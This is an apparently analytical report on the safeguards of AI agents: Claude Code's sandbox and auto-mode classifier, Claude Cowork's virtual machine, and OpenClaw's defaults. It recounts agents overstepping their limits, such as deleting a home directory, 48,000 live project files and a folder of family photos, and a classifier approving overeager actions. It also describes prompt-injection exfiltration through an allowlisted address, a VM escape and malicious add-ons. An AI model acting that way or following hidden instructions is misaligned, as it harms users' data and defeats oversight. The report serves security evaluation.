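Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025 as its first technical answer to approval fatigue. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the workspace, but has no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run most commands there without asking. Anthropic found in internal use that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented, and it comes from Anthropic's staff, who know far more about agents than most customers do. Still, the sandbox is a safer way to reduce prompts than "always allow", because a mistaken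 command can't change files outside the workspace.

By default, however, Claude Code may retry a command outside the sandbox, and an existing permission rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's click or a persuasive injected instruction can also cause a command to run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries, but the user has to know it exists.

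A permission prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying such steps until after the trust prompt.

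In the internal test described in the first section, Claude Code sent off cloud passwords in 24 of 25 runs. The test exposed a different weakness, because the harmful request came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and it concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this.

Once someone had pasted the prompt, the model offered almost no protection. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not measure how often people fall for such messages.

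### Auto mode

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called permission prompts before every file change and command "a safe default". Auto mode was then a preview for users who wanted fewer interruptions. By August, Anthropic argued that auto mode was safer than the prompts.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without a check, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers it again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files, so neither can lead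 it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex's automatic review is similar to Claude Code's auto mode but checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto mode can also run without a sandbox, in which case a harmful command that the classifier misses runs with all the user's permissions.

Anthropic's figure of about 83 per cent comes from a test of how often the classifier catches overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. The test contained 52 real cases from Anthropic's own staff, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic also collected only cases that someone had refused or flagged afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

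In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history on the server.

This supports part of Wang and colleagues' argument that people must stay involved in security decisions because a request often leaves out information only the user has. The classifier did far better than people in the experiment with the testers, but that experiment measured only whether they recognised an obviously dangerous command.

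Another part of their argument is out of date. They pointed out that none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intention, and took this as evidence that the approach was not ready. Auto mode makes roughly this kind of check, and Anthropic had released a preview of it before their April count. It is now the default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan.

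Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. A non-technical user can't check actions that way, and probably gains from the classifier.

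### The deletions of August and September 2026

Three developers reported large losses within two months. The permission mode is unclear in all three cases, so we can't tell whether prompts or auto mode failed.

The first report, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, rests on a single post by a pseudonymous Reddit user. The user had asked for a backup on a Windows computer. The agent apparently mistook the user's profile folder for a backup in the wrong place, because the shell wrote its location as `/c/Users/` instead of the usual `C:\Users\`. It then deleted the folder with `rm -rf` and, according to the user, apologised for a "typo". The user reported losing an "entire drive", but the command covered only the profile folder. The report appeared on 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default, so if the default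 settings were in use, the user must have approved the command.

The second case is easier to check because the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, is named. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot wanted a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude proposed a check for agents that were still running, but he found the code too complicated. Claude then began a safety review of the script. Anthropic's software classified the work as risky and switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, which ran a test that mistakenly targeted his home directory for deletion. He lost 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware suggests that the change of model may have contributed, but one incident can't show that the newer model would have avoided the error.

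By November, Claude Code had a check for `rm` commands that target the home, working or root directory. In auto mode and bypass mode, it prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and that programs other than `rm` can delete the same directories, so it also recommends using the sandbox.

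The third case is the best documented, but the evidence comes from the developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces it to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost. The developer was repairing software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

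The existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The agent then told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

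A permission prompt would have helped little unless the developer had read the script and known about the junctions. The classifier might have missed the junctions too, since it does not receive the output of the agent's commands, such as folder listings. A sandbox could have blocked the deletion if the live project lay outside the folders where the agent could write. But as Antipov points out, Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2. The script also damaged the project's `.git` folder, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. Codex's default sandbox makes that folder read-only, which would probably have saved the earlier versions.

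## Claude Cowork: an agent sold to people who do not program

Claude Cowork is essentially Claude Code with an interface for office workers and a virtual machine that Anthropic sets up for them. The virtual machine gives users strong isolation, but they still have to choose which files to expose, decide which add-ons to trust and notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic's advice on these tasks is hard to reconcile with its advertising.

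### The launch and the intended users

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview" for Mac users on its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Developers had been using Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), offered "anyone—not just developers" a simpler way to do the same. Once a user gave Claude access to a folder, it could sort and rename downloads, turn screenshots into a list of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic's *The Future of AI at Work* (2026), an online event later that month, advertised Cowork as bringing Claude Code's power "to everyone".

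The audience grew quickly. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got Cowork on 16 January. The full release for Mac and Windows followed on 9 April, and versions for the web and phones began to appear on 7 July. On 16 September Anthropic started to merge Cowork with ordinary chat. In the merged version, users no longer choose Cowork. They describe what they want, and Claude decides whether to treat it as a question or a task.

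In December 2026 Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, advertised the agent for "non-coding knowledge work", with slogans such as "Say what, not how". It suggested jobs such as reconciling a folder of budget files, giving a batch of contracts a first review, and summarising a quarter's sales calls. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests the request "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date", which is similar to "clean up this folder".

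### Why Anthropic supplied the virtual machine

Claude Code's permission prompts relied on users being able to read shell commands, which Anthropic did not expect of Cowork's users. It concluded that the isolation boundary should be "absolute and always-on" when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Its general rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent, avoiding both too much friction for experts and too much trust in beginners.

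The first version of Cowork therefore ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using virtualisation software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their systems. The user only had to install the Claude app. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, describes how he noticed the isolation. He had asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready, and its first command began like this:

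`find /sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`

The odd path suggested that Cowork had attached Willison's folder to a separate environment. He then had Claude Code reverse-engineer the Claude app, and it found that the app downloads a Linux system and starts it in a virtual machine. Willison thought Cowork was a smart product because it gives users a sandbox without requiring them to know what one is. Someone who wants similar protection for OpenClaw on a Mac has to work through the five steps described in the first section.

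The agent ran inside a virtual machine and could access only two folders on the user's real computer, the one the user had chosen and one named `.claude`. Passwords stayed in the real computer's password store, and the virtual machine received only a temporary pass for the session. If the agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, the command that deleted years of a Claude Code user's family photos, `~/` would have referred to a directory inside the virtual machine. The photos would have survived unless they were in the folder the user had chosen.

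This design also removed Claude Code's option of running a command outside its sandbox, because no program outside the machine could grant an exception.

### The connected folder

Anthropic acknowledges that the agent can still damage anything in the connected folder, and it built three access modes to limit this. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but not change them. In read-write mode, it can also create, change and delete them. A third mode allows changes but no deletions. This mode would suit most tidying jobs, although the agent could presumably still overwrite a file's contents. Choosing a mode would take no technical skill, but neither Anthropic's starting guide nor its safety guide explains how to do it.

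A folder can also contain links to other places on the disk, like the junctions that led Claude Code's script into a developer's live project. Anthropic warns that the software must determine where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. If it checks first, a link inside the permitted folder could lead the agent out of it.

Cowork also asks the user before it permanently deletes files, but the user can only judge the description in the request. In February 2026 Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital fund, had Cowork organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. Cowork then deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs. *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes Claude's explanation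 that its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder Claude thought was separate and empty. The photographs weren't in the computer's trash. Davidov got them back through an iCloud recovery function that Apple's support staff told him about.

The evidence is Davidov's own account and a screenshot, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged. It is unclear whether his approval covered the command that deleted the photographs or whether that command ran without a further prompt. The virtual machine couldn't have prevented the deletion in either case, because Cowork had access to the folder. A better approval prompt might have prevented it. If the app, rather than the model, had listed the folder's name and the number of files to be deleted, Davidov could have seen the mistake without knowing anything about `rm`.

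### What moved out of the machine

In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the control loop, which sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, onto the user's real system. Shell commands and programs that Claude writes continued to run inside the virtual machine. Claude could then still answer when the virtual machine failed, and could help the user find the fault.

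Anthropic argues that this reduced security only slightly, since the machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a good argument about code, but the agent can also change files without running code. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, as of June 2026, lists several functions that ran outside the machine, including web access and reading and writing files in connected folders. A permission system in the Claude app enforced the limits on these functions.

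Such a system is still a form of isolation, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but Anthropic's experience suggests it is a weaker one. Across its products, the established virtualisation and sandboxing software held up, while components Anthropic had written itself failed. The change probably made little difference to a runaway `rm` command, which still ran inside the virtual machine. It mattered more for any flaw in the app's permission checks, which now ran outside it.

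Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These small programs, called local MCP servers, link Claude to other software on the computer. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit and tended to break when Anthropic updated it, and some needed to reach databases on the real computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow, but a private subscriber has no administrator. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's safety guide, warns that these connectors have the same permissions as any other program the user runs. Someone who installs a bad one has bypassed the virtual machine, probably without realising it.

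The virtual machine also had flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI got an agent to break out of it and reach files all over a Mac, and that Anthropic closed their report without a direct fix.

Most subscribers now depend much less on the local machine, because since 6 October new tasks on the individual plans normally run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that each session there gets its own temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or office network, and its outgoing traffic must pass through a checkpoint that the agent can't reconfigure. If a task needs a file from the user's computer, the Claude app on that computer receives the request and checks whether the user has connected the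 file's folder.

This keeps Claude's code away from the user's disk, but it doesn't protect the files in a connected folder. Anthropic says in its safety guide that isolation limits where the code runs, not what Claude can read or do. The move also reduces privacy, because Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, people with the merged version can't choose to run a task locally.

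### Files that left through a permitted address

Cowork's virtual machine blocked access to most of the internet, but it had to allow contact with Anthropic for Cowork to work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after the launch, showed how an attacker could exploit this. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file from the internet that supposedly teaches Claude about real estate. The file also contains instructions that the user can't see. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asks the user for approval. The estimate contains financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

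The filter had checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. PromptArmor used Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. The company reports that Opus 4.5, then known to resist such attacks better, also leaked customer records in a similar test involving a software project.

Anthropic knew about this flaw before it launched Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in October 2025, when it affected Claude's ability to run code in a chat. Anthropic first closed his report, but Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) records that on 30 October the company accepted that such flaws fell within its reporting programme and that it should not have closed the case. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic still hadn't fixed the flaw when it released Cowork.

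Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine. The repair added a checkpoint inside the machine that lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the session's own credential, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic concluded more broadly that allowing an address means allowing everything a program can do there. The same applies to any file-sharing site that a user adds to the permitted list. The safety guide's tip "Extend internet access only to sites you trust" would not have helped against PromptArmor's attack, because the site it used was Anthropic's.

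### The advertising and the safety guide

Several of the guide's warnings concern the very uses that Anthropic advertises.

| Subject | Product page, December 2026 | Safety guide, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial files | Point Claude at a folder of budget files and regional figures | Avoid giving Claude sensitive files, "like financial documents" |
| Supervision | "Close your laptop, it keeps going" | Watch for suspicious actions and stay close to tasks with real consequences |
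| Scheduled tasks | Set a task for any interval, and it runs unattended | Keep sensitive files and actions that are hard to undo out of such tasks |
| Deletion | "Deleting anything needs your approval" | Claude asks by default, but this does not cover its control of the screen |

Some of the tasks on the product page can be reconciled with the guide's advice. A weekly summary of website visits can run unattended without much danger, and the guide recommends starting with tasks of that kind. The financial files are harder to reconcile, because an accountant who took the advice literally could not do the work described on the product page.

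Anthropic's statements about deletion conflict. In late October, its guide *Use Claude Cowork safely* said that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". By 24 November Anthropic had narrowed this promise, and the guide now says that the protection doesn't cover "computer use", in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, and that Claude can delete files outside the connected folders this way. On 2 December the product page still carried the unqualified promise. A customer who had read only that page would expect Claude to ask before permanently deleting files, which it may not do during computer use.

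Anthropic has also changed how often Cowork asks for approval. At launch, it said Claude would ask before any significant action. Users now choose between three modes. In Manual, Claude pauses for approval. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and stops those it flags as unsafe. In Skip, Claude acts without approval or checks, with few exceptions. With the merged version, Anthropic is making Auto the default for individual and Team plans, while most Enterprise users start in Manual. In Auto, a connector left on "Needs approval" can send e-mail without asking if the check doesn't flag it. That doesn't fit the July promise in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*: "Nothing ships until you’ve reviewed and approved it."

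Auto may still be the better default for this audience. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Those were coding commands, though, and the check may do worse on an office task where the danger is sending the wrong attachment to the wrong person. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

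### How much still depends on the user

On launch day, Willison objected to a tip in the safety guide that told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". He thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. But he called Anthropic's warnings honest, because no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack, and he gave Cowork credit for running in a sandbox by default. He usually ran Claude Code himself with its permission checks switched off.

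PromptArmor endorsed Willison's objection, and The Decoder went further in *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, arguing that people can learn to spot phishing but cannot defend themselves against hidden instructions. This is a little too strong, since a user can refuse files from strangers, and the same article recommends caution with them. But once a file with hidden instructions is in the folder, a non-technical user has very few clues that anything is wrong.

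In the launch announcement, Anthropic responded that the whole industry was still working on agent safety, that these risks were not new with Cowork, and that users should take precautions, particularly while learning. The tip Willison criticised was still in the guide in November. Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic gives more practical advice, saying that users needn't check every command but should ask whether Claude is opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they requested.

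A person with no technical training can answer those questions, but the answers would not have exposed PromptArmor's attack. Claude opened a file in the folder it had been told to analyse and contacted Anthropic, as it always does. The visible evidence was in the shell command, which the user could display by expanding a box. An office worker would have had to read that command to catch the theft, and Anthropic had said such a person shouldn't be expected to do so.

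Anthropic nevertheless lists Cowork's reliance on the user as "N/A" in a table comparing its products. The entry for Claude Code is "Must interpret bash" (bash is a widely used shell). The comparison is fair if it refers only to the boundary around the agent's code, since nobody has to read a command to keep that boundary in place, but it is wrong as a description of what safe use requires. The safety guide gives ten pieces of advice, including keeping backups, judging the permissions of plug-ins and reviewing what scheduled tasks have done. It ends by telling users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases. The table also describes Cowork as a "sealed" virtual machine, although the same article explains that the control loop and local connectors had moved outside it.

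Apostol quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, who thinks technical skill still determines who is protected. She argues that skilled people know how to sandbox an agent and avoid risky connectors, and that Cowork's intended users mostly don't. Anthropic has largely handled the sandboxing for them. Her point about connectors still applies, and it became more important when Anthropic moved the local ones out of the machine.

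### Did users give informed consent?

Anthropic could reply that it explains the risks and that customers choose to accept them. Whether this is a good reply depends on what makes agreement valid. Under informed consent, the standard in medical ethics, a patient's signature justifies an operation only if the doctor has disclosed the risks and the patient has understood them and chosen freely. A patient under anaesthetic has nothing further to do, but a Cowork user has to keep taking precautions after agreeing, so the warnings must also be ones the user can act on.

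Anthropic discloses Cowork's risks fairly well, and more openly than most companies do. The safety guide states that attacks remain possible, that Claude's use of the screen is not sandboxed, and that Claude can permanently delete files. But there were two important gaps. The launch announcement warned about prompt injection only in general terms, although Anthropic had known for more than two months about a specific way files could be stolen. And for at least part of the autumn, the guide said Claude would ask before deleting files "in any mode", without mentioning the exception for deletions made through the screen.

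It is harder to tell whether users understand the warnings, because Anthropic has published no test of this. The guide explains prompt injection well, using the example of an e-mail containing an instruction for Claude to transfer $1,000. But readers also have to understand terms such as "MCPs" and "network egress permissions". The study of Android permissions described earlier gives little reason for optimism. Most participants paid no attention to a list that the phone showed them, whereas Cowork's warnings are in a help article that users have to look for.

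Using Cowork is mostly voluntary. Nobody has to subscribe, and Claude can't open a local folder through the app until the user connects it. The merger with chat makes using Cowork somewhat less voluntary, because a person who subscribed for a chatbot now has an agent in the same window, with Auto as the default in most plans, and may never have decided to start using one. Employees may have even less choice if Cowork is part of their job.

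A user can freely agree to an action that has been falsely described. Davidov freely agreed to let the agent delete temporary Office files. If the agent treated that answer as permission to delete the folder that held the photographs, he had not consented to that, because the request described a different deletion.

The warnings' biggest weakness is that users can't always act on them. Anyone can make a separate folder for Claude, put copies in it and keep the originals elsewhere, which would have saved the Davidovs' photographs. But judging a plug-in's permissions takes knowledge that Cowork's intended users mostly lack. Even an expert may miss an attack written in invisible text unless they inspect the commands, and nobody can watch a task that runs at six in the morning with the laptop closed.

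## OpenClaw: open-source software that users install and secure themselves

Anthropic sets up the virtual machine for Cowork's users, but OpenClaw's users have to arrange their own isolation. Until they do, the agent runs commands on their computer without a sandbox and without asking first. The default settings protect OpenClaw fairly well against strangers who try to connect to it or send it messages, but they do little to limit the damage from the agent's mistakes.

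### What OpenClaw is and who installed it

OpenClaw is a free assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server and message through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar app. Fortune (2026) reports that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it to help "manage his digital life", and that it can read files, write e-mails, shop online and manage a calendar. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and starts the agent when a message arrives. A schedule can also start the agent, so it may be working when nobody has written to it. The agent uses a language model from a provider the user chooses.

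The project began on 25 November 2025 as a relay for WhatsApp messages. It became Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January (Willison, 2026). Researchers used these names to tell older installations from newer ones.

OpenClaw became popular quickly. Steinberger reported two million visitors in a week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers star projects they like. By May, Pirch and colleagues counted over 360,000, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. Stars measure interest among people with GitHub accounts, so they are a poor measure of how many non-programmers installed it.

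The evidence that OpenClaw has reached a wider audience is indirect. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, describes online influencers who recommended running it on a rented server, and users who clicked through the setup without understanding what they were configuring. Steinberger warned that "Most non-techies should not install this." OpenClaw has nevertheless become easier to install. In July, OpenClaw (2026) announced an overhaul of the setup process and major updates to the phone and Mac apps, and OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) describes a shorter setup for people whose machine already has access to an AI model.

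### Five decisions and their defaults

Anyone who installs OpenClaw has to make five decisions or accept the defaults. The table draws on OpenClaw's *Security* (July 2026 version), *Configuration* (as of September) and *Network exposure* (as of October). The rule on add-ons comes from the notes for release 2026.3.31 (OpenClaw, 2026).

| Decision | Default on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|
| Which machines can connect to the Gateway | Only the computer itself |
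| How a connection proves who it is | With a token, a long password that the setup creates |
| Who may message the agent | People the owner has approved |
| Where commands run, and whether the agent asks first | On the real computer, without asking |
| Which add-ons to install | The user's choice, but OpenClaw blocks an installation if its code scan finds serious danger or fails |

On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent receives a code, and the agent ignores the stranger until the owner approves that code with a typed command. This is a sensible default, and a beginner gets it without doing anything. But it doesn't stop prompt injection through material the agent reads for its owner, such as a web page or an e-mail attachment, as the maintainers acknowledge in their security guide.

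### Was it open to the network by default?

Only programs on the same computer can connect to a program that listens at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. A program that listens at 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the computer is attached to, which on a rented server usually includes the internet. Anyone who reaches OpenClaw's control panel and gets past its login can give the agent orders.

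Sources disagree about which address was the default in early 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard claimed that OpenClaw listened at 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", whereas Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes it as local by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which generally defends the project, checked the code and found that the ordinary version used the loopback address, while the Docker version used 0.0.0.0 because a program in a container is otherwise unreachable from outside it.

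The October documentation describes the same split. Someone who puts the Gateway in a container for safety gets the more open network setting. That setting alone doesn't put the Gateway on the internet. The user must also open a port (a numbered entrance for network traffic), and the Gateway won't start at an open address without a login. But a user who opens the port may wrongly rely on the server's firewall. Docker routes this traffic around the firewall's usual rules for incoming connections, so the user has to write separate rules for it.

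Users of the ordinary version could also expose it, and Cruz explains how this tended to happen:

1. The user wants to reach the assistant while away from home, so during setup they choose "LAN", which makes the Gateway listen on every network.
2. The browser refuses to open the control panel properly, because the connection is neither local nor encrypted. The error message also contains the name of a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that removes the obstacle.
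3. The user turns that setting on. Others keep the Gateway local and put a relay program in front of it, so that OpenClaw mistakes every visitor for a local one.
4. With the first method, the Gateway still demands a password or token, but it accepts the single letter "a".

A frustrated beginner will try the setting named in the error message. A default protects users poorly if the product's main appeal, an assistant available from anywhere, gives them a reason to change it.

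The maintainers closed several of these gaps. They tightened the login check on 26 January and removed the option of running without a login in release 2026.1.29 on 30 January. The same release strengthened the security warning shown during setup (OpenClaw, 2026). By October the Gateway rejected blank passwords, passwords copied from the documentation, and logins through a relay the user had not configured. A short password apparently still works, although OpenClaw's audit command warns about anything under 24 characters.

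### The sandbox is still off

No version of OpenClaw's documentation from 2026 has the sandbox on by default. On 12 January, when the software was still called Clawdbot, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) described the sandbox as optional. The May version of *Sandboxing* said, "Sandboxing is off by default." The September configuration guide still gives "off" as the default, and the November overview of the project's "conservative defaults" doesn't mention a sandbox.

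The February code check listed human confirmation before commands among OpenClaw's default protections. By July, the maintainers' guide stated that commands run on the user's machine without approval requests, and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Either the default became looser in the spring or the February analysis was wrong. In July, a person could send "clean up this folder" from a phone, and the default settings would not stop the agent from running the `find` command from the first section on the real files.

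The newer controls mostly help people who look for them. Code Pipelines' *OpenClaw adds auto approvals for exec commands* (2026) describes an opt-in trial mode, much like Codex's automatic review, in which a second AI model reviews low-risk commands and leaves uncertain ones to the user. Release 2026.8.1 added permission modes for individual sessions, but existing sessions kept their previous setting unless the user chose a mode.

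To turn on the sandbox, the user installs Docker, runs `scripts/sandbox-setup.sh` to build the container image, and sets `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` to "all" or "non-main" in a configuration file. The documentation's shortest example uses "non-main", which puts group chats in the sandbox but leaves the owner's main conversation on the real computer. A beginner who copied that example could reasonably believe that the sandbox also covered requests typed into the main conversation.

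Even when the user sets the right value, ordinary jobs may fail. The container lacks Node, a program that some add-ons need, and has no network access by default, so the agent can't install software in it. For the agent to tidy a folder, the user must also attach that folder with write permission, which again leaves its contents unprotected.

### Add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are written instructions for a task and can include programs. Anyone can publish them on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that criminals had uploaded 14 fake skills there within days. That month, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills, according to Pirch and colleagues.

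The March release made OpenClaw stricter about code that failed its scan, though users can override the block with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". But in June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further malicious skills, including two that installed programs for stealing data from Macs.

The maintainers advise people to load only plug-ins they explicitly trust. This is hard even for someone who reads a skill before installing it. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model selects its tools only when it carries out the job, so the same skill can lead to different commands on different occasions. A non-technical user can judge a skill only by its name, its description and perhaps its popularity, all of which an attacker can fake.

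### How many installations were exposed?

Security companies found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels on the open internet in early 2026, but their totals vary widely. Censys and Cruz each published a scan, and SecurityScorecard described a third in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early figures. SecurityScorecard also supplied the headline number in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. CyberDesserts (2026) added a later Censys count in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

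| Count | Scanner and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys, 31 January | Web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| Over 30,000 | Cruz, 27 January to 8 February | All the different installations seen in daily scans of port 18789, OpenClaw's usual one |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, published 9 February | Control panels at 28,663 addresses, found through their icons, certificates and domain names |
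| Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, later reading | The company's running count after further growth |
| 63,070 | Censys, 31 March, reported by CyberDesserts | Installations that answered on that day |

Much of the difference between the published counts comes from timing. SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000 installations in its first 24 hours and then updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so news articles reported different numbers depending on when they were written. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives 42,900 addresses, about 50% more than Infosecurity Magazine's figure. Penligent, a security vendor, traces a claim of more than 220,000 to the same dashboard.

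The scanners also counted different things. Cruz's total is cumulative, so it includes servers that have since been shut down. It leaves out installations on other ports, which SecurityScorecard's broader search could find. One address can also host several installations, so SecurityScorecard's early count of installations is 40 per cent higher than its count of addresses.

Exposure as measured by Censys nearly tripled between the end of January and March. CyberDesserts takes the March figure as evidence that exposure had fallen sharply since February. That may be true, but it is much less certain if the February peak came from a different scanner.

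"Exposed" means that anyone could reach the control panel over the internet. Censys found that most of the panels still required a token to use them, so an attacker would have needed to guess the token, find an installation without one, or exploit a flaw in the software.

SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4 per cent of the installations as vulnerable to attacks that let an outsider run commands, although Infosecurity Magazine reports 63 per cent as vulnerable. Neither figure shows how many of these apparently vulnerable installations had been broken into. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78 per cent of installations still carried one of the software's older names. This was not necessarily a sign of neglect, because the name OpenClaw was only ten days old when the company published its report. But those installations probably lacked the late-January repairs, and attackers were already looking for them.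 Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes.

No one knows what share of all installations these figures represent, because nobody has counted the installations that accept only local connections. Those are safe from strangers on the internet, but their agents can still delete the owner's files.

### What people's settings looked like

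A small survey in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many users changed the defaults. On 27 April 2026, the researchers collected every publicly indexed file on GitHub named `openclaw.json`, which holds an installation's settings. They found 104 files in 88 projects. Of the files, 36 were backups of settings that people had used, 14 came from active deployments, and most of the others were templates.

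None of the 36 backups had the sandbox turned on, though 29 had authentication set up. None of the 14 active deployments had the sandbox on either. People who store their settings on GitHub are probably more technical than the average user, which makes the result more worrying. But careful people may avoid publishing their settings, so the sample could be biased in either direction.

The figure of zero may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues looked for the sandbox under `tools.sandbox`, while the documented setting is `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode`. They could therefore have counted a file with the sandbox on as one without it. It would be safer to repeat the survey with the documented setting before relying on the figure.

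The 29 files with authentication may reflect OpenClaw's defaults. OpenClaw had required a login since the end of January, and its setup creates a token automatically, so many of these users may have made no decision about security. Defaults would explain both results, since people had the protection that came with the installation and lacked the one they had to add. This explanation is simpler than that of Zhang and colleagues, who interpret the files as the work of people who cared about security but protected the wrong thing.

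### Can one command make up for the defaults?

In the November version of OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers argue that OpenClaw comes with "conservative defaults", that people who keep them are "in good shape", and that one command shows whether the settings have drifted.

An ordinary installation is well protected against access by outsiders, since it listens only locally, requires a login and ignores messages from strangers. But these protections don't limit what the agent itself may do. In their July guide, the maintainers advised assuming that the model can be manipulated and designing the system to limit the resulting damage. An agent that can run any command directly on the user's computer without approval doesn't meet that standard.

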